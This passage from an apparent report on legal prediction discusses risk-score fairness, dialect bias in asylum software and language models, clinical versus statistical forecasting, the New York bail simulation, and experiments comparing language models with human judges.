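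A narrative's quality depends on the writer and on who is willing to talk, and it has no measured error rate. But it can include facts that the scores omit and that may also matter to the forecast. Olver and colleagues found that cultural connection, and progress in programmes combining mainstream and traditional healing, were associated with less reoffending. This gives some support to the psychiatrist's view in *R v Taylor* that exploring te ao Māori might lower the man's risk, although the association can't show that it would in his case.

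### Dialect recognition in German asylum cases

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used speech analysis software to help check the origin of asylum applicants who have no valid identity papers. The applicant describes a picture aloud for a minute or two. The software compares the recording with samples of known languages and dialects and lists likely matches with percentages. The result goes into the file, and the official can use it to choose interview questions or to decide whether to ask a human language expert. The office treats the result as an indication of origin, not as proof.

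In the system's early years, the German government reported error rates of roughly 15% to 20%. An overall rate is a poor guide to the risk of error for a particular applicant. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recordings are in a common dialect, which the software recognises 90% of the time, and 100 are in a rarer one, which it recognises 40% of the time. It would be right in 850 cases and wrong in 150, an error rate of 15%, but it would misidentify most speakers of the rarer dialect. An official therefore needs the error rate for the dialect the applicant claims to speak.

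Even a correct dialect match may not show where an applicant comes from. Dialects cross borders, and applicants may have grown up in exile, have parents from different regions, or adjust their speech so that an interpreter can understand it. An official can reasonably ask about these things when there is a mismatch. But if the official treats the mismatch as a sign of lying, a technical error can damage the applicant's credibility on every other point.

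### Language models and African American English

A language model may judge people by their dialect even when the prompt doesn't mention race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave five models pairs of texts in African American English and Standard American English, and asked what the speakers were like. The prompts did not mention race, but the models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs.

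In one experiment, the models had to decide hypothetical criminal cases in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said, unrelated to the crime. They chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant spoke African American English and 62.1% when he spoke Standard American English. When the choice was between life imprisonment and death for murder, they chose death in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of Standard American English. Dialect should have made no difference to either decision, though these percentages do not predict the size of the effect in a real case, because no court decides cases this way.

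The models included GPT-4, then among the most capable. Larger models and those trained on human feedback gave more positive answers to direct questions about Black people, but their prejudice against the dialect did not shrink in the same way. A vendor that tests a model only with direct questions about race could therefore miss the problem.

The pattern has also appeared in later models and in German. Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found bias against dialect speakers in every model they tested. Naming the speaker as a dialect speaker, however, increased the bias more than the dialect text itself did. Telling staff to remove every mention of a person's background might therefore help with one model and do little with another.

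Since models change quickly, a court should test the version it plans to use. Staff could take old statements, have fluent speakers rewrite them in the standard language without changing the meaning, and compare the model's summaries or recommendations for the two versions. They should also check that the model interprets the originals correctly, because misreading a phrase can do as much harm as prejudice.

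### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a tool with none of these faults may be impossible to make fair by every common measure. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and half of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| Will not reoffend | 60 | 80 |
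| Flagged and reoffend | 24 | 12 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 24 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 24/60 = 40% | 12/80 = 15% |

A judge can read a flag in the same way for both groups, because it is right half the time in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is much more likely to get a flag in group A. The reason is arithmetic, as Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

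false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − v) / v] × share of reoffenders flagged

Here v is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If v and the share of reoffenders who are flagged are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the tool makes no false positives or flags no reoffenders. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 15% while still flagging 24 reoffenders, the tool could flag only nine people who don't reoffend. A flag would then mean a 73% chance of reoffending in group A, but a 50% chance in group B.

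In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, had rated as higher risk about 45% of Black defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, compared with about 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The tool's owner replied that its ratings were about equally accurate for the Black and white defendants who received them, which can be true even if ProPublica's figures are correct.

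Deciding which measure matters more means deciding which unfairness to accept, a value judgment that arithmetic cannot settle. One view is that a court should treat people with the same risk alike, so a flag should indicate the same risk in every group. The opposing view is that people who would not have reoffended should not face more detention because others in their group reoffend more often, especially if past injustice helps explain the difference. The base rates are also open to challenge, since uneven policing may account for part of the difference between groups.

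### What a user can do

An agency that doubts a tool can test it on the people it will be used on. British Columbia did this and reported that its tool predicted reoffending well for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. But results for small groups are uncertain, and if a test follows people for three years, officials will be making decisions without its results for at least that long. Any bias in local police records will also affect the results.

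A user who has enough data can recalibrate the tool by replacing its stated percentages with the rates observed in each group. In the lowest band of the Criminal Risk Index, Indigenous men would get 12% and other men 5%. The percentages would then match the records, but the ranking within each group would be no better. An Indigenous man would also appear more dangerous than a non-Indigenous man in the same band, possibly because police watch his community more closely.

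Using a separate model for each group also allows each factor's weight to differ between groups. This can correct errors such as overestimating women's risk by treating them like men, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research to show can happen. If the groups are ethnic, the user has to decide who belongs to which one. Hart told the court in Ewert's case that membership depends on how people identify themselves, and that people adopt another culture to different degrees. A separate model is also built from fewer cases, and many people would object on principle to a formula that changes with a defendant's ethnicity.

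The remaining choice is not to use the score, which avoids a known error but leaves the decision to people whose errors may be larger. A 2022 audit by Canada's Auditor General, which the ombudsman describes, found that staff were more likely to override the Custody Rating Scale towards higher security for Indigenous prisoners, and less likely to move them down to minimum security. Staff would still have this tendency without the scale.

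How an agency should use an imperfect score depends on what the score is for. If the agency uses it to offer voluntary treatment, it should also offer places to people whose risk the score may understate. It should not rely on the score to refuse someone release until it has checked both ranking and calibration for that person's group.

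## Comparing the prediction with the people who now decide

A court that has tested a tool also needs to know how well its own judges or officials make the same forecast. If they do much worse, rejecting even a mediocre tool could lead to more mistakes. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, say the earliest such comparison they know of is a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Burgess, which the Illinois parole board published in 1928. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted those that experts thought favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also made no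 prediction in many cases, whereas the count covered everyone.

### Collecting facts and combining them

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked, in general terms, whether it is more accurate to weigh the collected facts about a person by judgment or to combine them with a fixed formula. Psychologists call these methods clinical and statistical prediction. They differ in how they combine the facts, so either can use records, test results or human impressions.

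| | Combined by judgment | Combined by formula |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A judge reads a criminal record and estimates the risk | The PSA adds up points for the same record |
| Human impressions | A parole board discusses how a prisoner behaved at interview | A formula includes the interviewer's rating of the prisoner's attitude |

People may be good at noticing relevant facts and still be poor at combining them. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. Pathologists rated nine features of each patient's biopsy and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well.

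*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined research on human health and behaviour to compare people's judgment with "mechanical" methods, meaning any procedure that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies, and people were clearly better in 6% to 16%. There was little difference in the rest.

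In one version of the analysis, reported in Grove and Meehl's earlier account of this work, the formula did better in 64 of 136 studies, the two were roughly equal in 64, and people did better in eight. A difference of 60% to 50% correct was enough for a study to count as favouring one side. In most of the studies, people had all the facts the formula used and more. Experience and professional training made little difference to the result. According to Grove and colleagues, people did worse relative to the formula when the facts included an interview, which is a warning for courts that rely on seeing the person.

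Grove and Meehl thought a tie in accuracy should count in favour of the formula because it is cheaper. That is reasonable for a busy clinic, but a court may have other reasons to prefer a person. The studies are old and cover subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They make it likely that a well-built formula will at least match the people who now decide, but they can't show that a particular vendor's tool will.

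A formula can predict well even if nobody has calculated the best weights. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes the psychologist Robyn Dawes's study of graduate admissions in his own department. Professors gave each applicant an overall rating from 1 to 6. Dawes put the applicants' grades, test scores and the rigour of their colleges on a common scale and added them up. The sum predicted first-year performance better than the professors' ratings did. Dawes and colleagues explain that when the facts overlap and all count in the expected direction, different weights produce similar rankings. This may be why rounding the weights in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to whole points does little harm.

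### The Pennsylvania parole interviews

The example in Dawes and colleagues that is closest to adjudication comes from Pennsylvania. Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners due to be considered for parole. The board reached a final decision in 743 cases and granted parole in 84.7% of them. It followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case.

The interviewers also rated each prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. About a quarter of the released prisoners failed within a year, for example by breaking their parole conditions, absconding or being caught for a new offence. The highest correlation between the ratings and the outcomes was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number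 of prison rule violations had a correlation of 0.22, although the interviewers had the same kind of background information.

Neither result is impressive, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The interviewers did better on one measure. Among people convicted of new offences, their ratings of potential for assault correlated at 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, but a simple record of past heroin use correlated at 0.45.

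The comparison may be unfair to the interviewers, because nobody could observe how the prisoners whom the board kept inside would have behaved if released. If the interviewers had correctly picked out the most dangerous men, their best predictions would be missing from the results. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics have to invent a different excuse for every study that favours a formula. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the whole body of research, but the problem remains in this study, because the board almost always followed the interviewers. The results do show that the ratings were of little use for distinguishing among the people the board released.

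### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known exception to relying on formulas. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep the 84% estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many such facts, and together they may affect a good number of cases.

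Judges and officials can easily believe that they have found a broken leg when they haven't. Grove and Meehl test this belief with some arithmetic. For a yes-or-no prediction, let d be the share of cases in which a person departs from the formula, and w the share of those departures in which the person is right. Then:

person's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d × (2w − 1)

An official who sometimes departs from a formula does better than the formula only if more than half of the departures are right. Suppose the official departs in 100 of 1,000 cases and is right in 40. The formula is right in the other 60, so the official makes 20 more mistakes than the formula. Grove and Meehl conclude that people's departures are usually wrong, since people rarely do better than formulas in the research.

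They also point out a gap in this argument. Some departures happen because the official noticed something exceptional, and others because the official weighed ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose 20 of the 100 departures involved a real exception, and the official was right in 15 of those but only 25 of the other 80. Forbidding every departure would prevent a net 20 mistakes, while forbidding only the 20 that involved real exceptions would add a net ten. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of departure. Angelova and colleagues (2025) have since found that 90% of bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm when they did so.

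People see too many exceptions partly because they remember the times an exception saved them from a mistake and forget the times it caused one. They may also fail to notice how common it is for a case to have something unusual about it. At the University of Oregon, Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above a cut-off score, but he secretly included some below it who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, another applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength.

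The broken leg is a good reason to depart from the formula because the fact is certain and so is its effect. The same is true of a defendant who will be in hospital on the day of the hearing, and of the man in Harris County whose record showed a missed hearing because he was in custody elsewhere. Both the fact and its effect are much less certain when a judge expects a defendant to turn up because he has a supportive aunt. The aunt may be less supportive than the judge thinks, and many people who miss hearings have supportive relatives too. Grove and Meehl therefore advise departing from a formula only occasionally, when the exception is clear.

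A more general objection is that statistics describe groups and so don't apply to a unique individual. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a doctor who recommends an operation but won't say how often it succeeds because no two patients are alike, when the patient would rightly want to know. Grove and Meehl accept that choosing the group is difficult. Meehl's own estimated chance of dying within a year rose when an actuary included his heart condition and fell when the actuary included his daily five-mile walk. A judge can fairly ask why a tool compares the defendant with one group rather than another, but avoiding the figure would not make the judge's own estimate any more individual.

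### Mistakes that judges make

Courts might hope that professional judges are less prone to error than the clinicians in these studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review experiments in which researchers gave judges or jurors short written cases and changed a detail. Some of the errors they found bear directly on forecasting:

- Anchoring means staying too close to a number one has already heard, such as a prosecutor's proposal.
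- Confirmation bias means looking for evidence that supports an early impression.
- Hindsight bias means believing, after something has happened, that it was easy to foresee.
- The base-rate fallacy means ignoring how common the outcome is.

A judge who forgets that new violent arrests are rare will overestimate the risk from almost anyone with a violent record. Experiments have also found bias against people outside the judge's own group and leniency towards women, and studies of real decisions suggest the same. There is some evidence that judges commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. After deciding a case one way, judges were slightly less likely to decide the next case the same way.

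Judges also use fewer facts than they think they do. In a 1975 study, judges said they set bail by considering the charges, criminal history, employment and local ties, but they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants. The same researcher found similar results in the records of two British courts.

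Simple rules can be surprisingly accurate, so relying on two facts isn't necessarily a mistake. It is a mistake if those facts don't predict the outcome. The experiments show that judges can go wrong in particular ways, but they don't measure how often judges' forecasts are wrong in court. Judges may also differ without either making an error. A strict judge may estimate the same risk as a lenient one but care more about preventing a crime than about avoiding needless detention.

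### Making the comparison fair

Researchers should test the people and the formula on the same outcome in the same cases, without letting either skip the hard ones. Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which clinicians could decline to answer but the formula could not. Researchers should also test the formula on cases its developers did not use to build it.

Ideally, the judge and the formula would have the same information. If the judge has more and still does worse, the comparison clearly favors the formula. If the judge has more and does better, Dawes and colleagues point out that a formula with the extra facts might have done better still. A court can still learn from this result, because it shows that the judges know something worth recording.

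The hardest part of the comparison is finding out what the judge predicted, because court files record the judge's decision rather than the forecast behind it. A judge may be pursuing aims that the comparison leaves out, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may reflect a good forecast combined with another consideration. Economists call this the problem of omitted payoffs.

For example, suppose a judge detains a defendant only if the expected harm from a missed hearing is greater than the harm of detention. If detention always prevents the missed hearing, she should detain when:

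p × h > c, or p > c/h

A judge might detain a defendant only when the chance of a missed hearing is above a threshold, equal to the harm of detention divided by the harm of a missed hearing. Defendant A has a 40% chance of missing a hearing and is the only carer of a baby. Defendant B has a 30% chance and no dependants. If the judge thinks detaining A would do half as much harm as a missed hearing, his threshold is 50% and she releases him. If she thinks detaining B would do a quarter as much harm as a missed hearing, his threshold is 25% and she detains him. She has then detained the man who is less likely to miss his hearing, without misjudging either man's risk. Whether the law allows her to consider the baby is a separate question.

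A court can avoid this problem by asking its judges to write down a percentage for each defendant before they see the tool's estimate or make a decision. It can then score both sets of forecasts with the Brier score, a standard measure of error for probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

In this formula, p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A judge who gives a defendant a 70% chance of missing court scores 0.09 if the defendant misses court and 0.49 if the defendant attends. The court would still see outcomes only for people it released, and judges might take more care than usual because they know someone is checking.

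### The New York bail simulation

Most courts have decisions on file but no written forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a way to use such files in a study of bail in New York City. They chose bail partly to reduce the problem of omitted payoffs. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the law required these judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, whereas a sentencing judge also considers punishment and deterrence.

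The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict what released defendants would do. The model is a series of decision trees, each built to correct errors left by the earlier ones. Because cases were randomly assigned to judges, the researchers could deal with the selective labels problem by using the lenient judges' cases to test the strict judges' choices.

In an invented example, lenient and strict judges each handle 1,000 defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 210 miss a hearing, and the strict judges release 700, of whom 140 miss one. The strict judges therefore detain 200 more people and prevent 70 missed hearings. The model then picks the 200 riskiest of the 900 defendants the lenient judges released. If 100 of those 200 missed a hearing, detaining all 200 would have left 110 missed hearings instead of the strict judges' 140, with the same number of people in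 jail. The court has a record of which of the 200 missed a hearing because the lenient judges released them all.

In the real data, strict judges drew their extra detentions from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the next riskiest people. If they had followed the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime with 48.2% as many extra detentions, or a 75.8% larger reduction with the same number.

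Kleinberg and colleagues next simulated a policy in which the model ranked everyone, including defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. The files don't record what those people would have done if released, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions. The worst case amounted to assuming that every jailed defendant would have offended.

| Simulated policy | Worst case | Best case |
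|---|---|---|
| Detain as many people as the judges did | 14.4% less crime | 24.7% less crime |
| Allow as much crime as the judges did | 18.5% less detention | 41.9% less detention |

The two rows are alternatives, so a city could not have both 24.7% less crime and 41.9% less detention. "Crime" is a misleading word for the main outcome, which was failure to appear in court. But some gain remained even under the worst assumption, which is strong evidence that the judges were ranking defendants badly. The model could also achieve the gains while reducing racial disparities, and they remained when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges cared about a defendant's job or marriage.

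The judges seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release high-risk defendants if the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous if it was serious. The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and following its predictions would have led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did. Such a model reproduces the judges' usual habits but removes much of the variation from case to case, so inconsistency was probably part of the problem.

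### Later tests of the bail result

UChicago Crime Lab (2024) defines a systematic prediction mistake as a decision that results from misjudging how likely a group of defendants is to miss court, rather than from the judge's preferences. Suppose a judge releases young defendants more readily because she thinks jail harms them more. That preference could explain why she releases a risky 19-year-old and detains a safer 40-year-old, but not why she regularly releases risky 19-year-olds and detains safer ones in otherwise similar circumstances, unless she knows something about them that isn't in the file.

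Rambachan (2024) used the same New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported a figure of at least 32% from his study, so the estimate appears to have changed between versions. The other judges may also make mistakes, but different aims or better information could also explain their decisions.

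Rambachan found that using a model in place of judges where they make systematic mistakes would improve results. Whether replacing every decision would also improve them depended on how much weight one gives to detention and to missed hearings. This supports using a model for the kinds of case that judges get wrong much more than it supports automating all bail decisions.

Results have differed with other tools and in other places. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied judges whose only options were release on a signature, a small cash bail or a large one. The PSA's recommendations had a higher rate of false positives than the judges' own decisions, so following them would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often. A county that buys a nine-factor score sheet shouldn't expect the same gains as from the New York model.

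Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if Virginia judges had always followed a tool that recommended alternatives to prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation is less reliable than the New York one because it assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The result fits the legislature's aim of sending fewer low-risk people to prison, but a comparison that counted only reoffending would have made the tool look like a failure.

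### Laboratory contests between people and scores

A laboratory test can avoid the problems of unseen outcomes and hidden aims by using old cases with known outcomes and asking people only for a prediction. In Dressel and Farid (2018), people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants, including their age and criminal history, and predicted who would reoffend about as well as COMPAS did. *Psychological AI* cites this kind of result as showing that a commercial tool with more than 130 variables can't predict better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience.

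That conclusion depends heavily on the feedback participants received. They learned immediately after each prediction whether they had been right, so someone who started by expecting most defendants to reoffend could soon correct the mistake. A judge may hear months later that a defendant was arrested, or never hear at all. When Lin and colleagues (2020) withheld immediate feedback, people were considerably less accurate, and algorithms did better by comparison.

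In both studies, a researcher had also already selected the relevant facts and presented them in the same order for every case. A real judge has to find them among police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments written in different styles, while lawyers on each side argue about what matters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a description of the laboratory predictions as "boosted", because the researchers had done part of the work for the participants. But the participants could not learn anything useful from a hearing, as a judge might, so the studies may also underestimate how well some judges predict.

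The results suggest two inexpensive changes for a court that doesn't want a risk score. It could give judges a standard summary of the few facts that best predict the outcome, and regularly tell them what happened to the people they released. Neither change is as well supported by evidence as a tested formula, and feedback about released defendants alone could teach judges to notice only mistaken releases. The court could measure whether the changes help by comparing judges' written forecasts from before and after.

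### Desert, care and belonging

When the only legal question is whether a defendant will return to court, a better forecast answers most of it. Sentencing, child protection and deportation also require a normative judgment. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts already use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation. If a tool predicts better than the people who now decide, that is a reason to prefer its forecast, but someone still has to make the normative judgment. In *R v Taylor*, Justice Grice would still have had to decide how much punishment the man deserved, even if a formula had predicted reoffending far better than the psychologist and the psychiatrist did.

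Decisions about care are harder to separate from forecasts. Suppose a tool gives a 20% chance of another neglect report if a boy stays with his grandmother and a 12% chance if he goes into foster care, and an official lets him stay. The official may have decided that the boy's bond with his grandmother is worth the extra risk. But if she had written down her own estimate of 5% for the grandmother's home, she may instead have misjudged the danger. Her forecast would then need correcting, even if she saw the better figure and still thought he should stay.

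A tribunal may have to decide whether to deport a man who has lived in the country since he was three and has committed a serious crime. A well-tested score could improve its estimate of whether he will offend again. The tribunal must still decide how much weight to give his ties to the country, including his children, his language and nearly all his memories.

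## Testing language models on sympathy, reasonableness and discretion

A risk score's factors don't include a deportee's children, language or memories. A language model can read his whole file, including letters from his family, and write a reasoned decision on whether he should stay. But no later event will show whether the decision gave his family ties the right weight, so nobody can calculate an AUC for such decisions.

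Researchers test language models by changing one fact in a case to see whether the model's decision changes, comparing its answers with people's, or hiding a known answer and asking the model to find it. These tests matter in practice because courts have started to use the models. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports surveys in which a majority of federal judges said they used AI tools in some way. One appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not affect the result of the case.

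### The war-crimes appeal

The best-known experiment was first run on human judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes with a real appeal from an international tribunal and invented briefs about a single legal issue. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the case materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically, although the portrayal was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

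The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' rulings, but the rates at which they upheld the decision against the two defendants differed by about 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same four versions to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the portrayal of the defendant did not. Law students had responded in the same way. Posner and Saran reworded the instructions in several ways to make the model decide more like the judges, but none of the changes worked. They call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who applies legal rules strictly and does not consider sympathy or a broader sense of fairness.

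The results for human judges are imprecise because Posner and Saran count only 31 judges, about eight for each version. By a standard formula, the true effect of sympathy could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 80 points, and the study could have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The model's strong response to a weak precedent may also not be a strength, since it is unclear whether a good judge should give such a precedent much weight.

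### The road accident

Posner and Saran's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used an experiment that Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had run with 61 federal judges. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a claim for damages after a car accident. Three things varied, giving eight versions:

- The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. One of these states applies a rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. The other applies a standard, which asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.
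- Kansas and Nebraska swapped roles as the place of the accident and the state where both parties lived.
- Either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, followed the law in 100% of its decisions, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, but some other models did not.

The judges don't seem to have decided at random, even though 52% is about what they would score by tossing a coin between the two possible answers. In an early draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge who always awarded full compensation would match the law in about half of the versions. In a summary of the study posted by Lutzi (2023), the researchers also say that judges who should have applied the standard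 tended to choose the law of the place of the accident, as the rule would have required.

The figures depend on how the researchers define an error. Posner and Saran, like Klerman and Spamann before them, count any "departure from the law" as an error, but they add that some departures may be legitimate. The rule requires a judge who finds that the accident happened in Kansas to apply Kansas law, while the standard requires the judge to weigh the place of the accident, the parties' homes and other connections. The law of the parties' shared home may usually apply, but a judge who gives more weight to the place of the accident is using discretion that the standard allows. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

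GPT-5's result could reasonably encourage a court that wanted a quick check on a technical point of law. The result is weaker evidence about harder cases, because the researchers chose a problem with an expected answer. Their article had also been public in draft since 2021, so GPT-5 may have been trained on a description of the problem.

In a lecture in April 2026, Posner suggested that the models' consistency might be a weakness. He said that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His point has some force for the accident case, where judges may have thought that a cap would leave an injured person with too little. It is weaker for the war-crimes appeal, because the law gave the judges no reason to treat a likeable defendant differently, and a less likeable one could fairly complain.

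### What counts as reasonable

Many legal standards depend on what is "reasonable", such as how long a shop may reasonably take to clean up a spill. Deciding this is partly a question of fact and partly a value judgment. In a 2018 survey, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia found that the amount people call reasonable usually falls between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) examined whether language models could predict such judgments and found initial evidence that the models reflect some of the concepts people use.

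*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, September 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It put 25 short questions about amounts to 500 Americans and 26 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3. Half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and half gave the amount they considered ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times, giving only a number.

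The researchers compared the models' answers with people's using P, a measure that works like the AUC. P is the chance that an answer from the models is higher than one from the people who said what amount was reasonable, so 0.5 means neither group tends to answer higher. For the acceptable delay to a building project, P was 0.52. The models' answers were reliably higher or lower on 19 of the 25 questions, but P was above 0.8 or below 0.2 on only four. Patel and colleagues therefore conclude that the models broadly track human judgment.

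Some of the gaps are large, however, and several of them favour the government or companies. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
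| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues write that no typical answer from the models was "wildly divergent" from the human one, which is hard to accept for detention, where the models' typical answer was nine times as long. American law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final deportation order, so the models may have been repeating a legal figure that most of the survey participants didn't know. If so, their answer was better informed about the law but doesn't show what ordinary people think is reasonable. The question about pollution calls for a forecast, which a court could check against records of what such companies did.

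The researchers also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of people who were white, male, older or more educated. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers, the average similarity was 0.702 for white participants and 0.686 for everyone else. Patel and colleagues describe the findings on demographics and on government and companies as preliminary.

### Too little variety

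Nearly all the models' answers gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while people's answers varied widely. Patel and colleagues say that the models treated a standard as if it were a rule. This may overstate the finding, because the questions gave no circumstances. If a pipe had burst, 24 hours would be too long to wait, and the study did not test whether the models' answers would change if the question mentioned such an emergency.

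There were exceptions, including immigrant detention, where the models' answers varied more than people's. Half of the human answers lay within 8 days of the human median, while half of the models' answers lay within 60 days of the models' median. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an even sharper disagreement between models. Researchers asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable opportunity if the other side could receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. A court that chose either model would get consistent advice, but it would also be adopting a view about whether promises matter for their own sake.

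Less variety in decisions can be an improvement where judges differ for no good reason, as the magistrates in Harris County seem to, but it also spreads mistakes. If one of ten judges misunderstands what hardship means for a tenant, about a tenth of tenants are affected, and an appeal court may notice that the other nine judges decide differently. If all ten rely on the same model and it makes that mistake, every tenant is affected, and the appeal court has no disagreement between judges to alert it.

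Low variety would be a particular problem for simulated juries, because twelve runs of one model lack the range of experience that different people bring to a jury. *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* describes research by Sun and colleagues (2025), who gave a hypothetical sexual-assault case to two versions of ChatGPT and one of Claude. They compared the models' verdicts with those of 752 university students from an earlier study. Because the case was hypothetical, this comparison can show whether a model agrees with the students but not which of them reached the right verdict.

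### Hiding an answer that somebody knows

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that no experiment can show whether a model has interpreted a legal text correctly, because there is no independent record of the correct meaning. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created such a record for contracts by taking real contracts and removing a term that the parties had negotiated, usually one about what should happen if some event occurred. They then described the event and asked readers to predict the missing term.

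| Reader | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | about half |
| Practising lawyers | 59% |
| Language models | 88% |

Guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. When the researchers rewrote a contract to favour the other side, the predictions changed to match. The models were almost always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed something unusual.

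The experiment is good evidence that models can recover what parties agreed. It is less certain that they can, as Arbel and Hoffman argue, supply a term the parties never discussed, because parties may leave a subject out when they cannot agree on it. The test also depends on the right answer being whatever the parties wrote, and no such text exists when a judge reduces a sentence because of a defendant's deprived childhood.

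### Do models respond to a person's background?

The findings on sympathy conflict, even for human judges. Sympathy had a large effect on judges in the war-crimes appeal, but Klerman and Spamann found no evidence of an effect in the accident case. Judges may feel more strongly about a man accused of war crimes than about a driver, or the first result may be partly due to its small sample.

Instructions seem to affect how language models decide cases. In six experiments with short written cases, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored justice when researchers told them to follow the law, and ignored legal rules when told to decide by what was just. Laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but in the war-crimes appeal, changing the instructions had not made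 GPT-4o less rigid.

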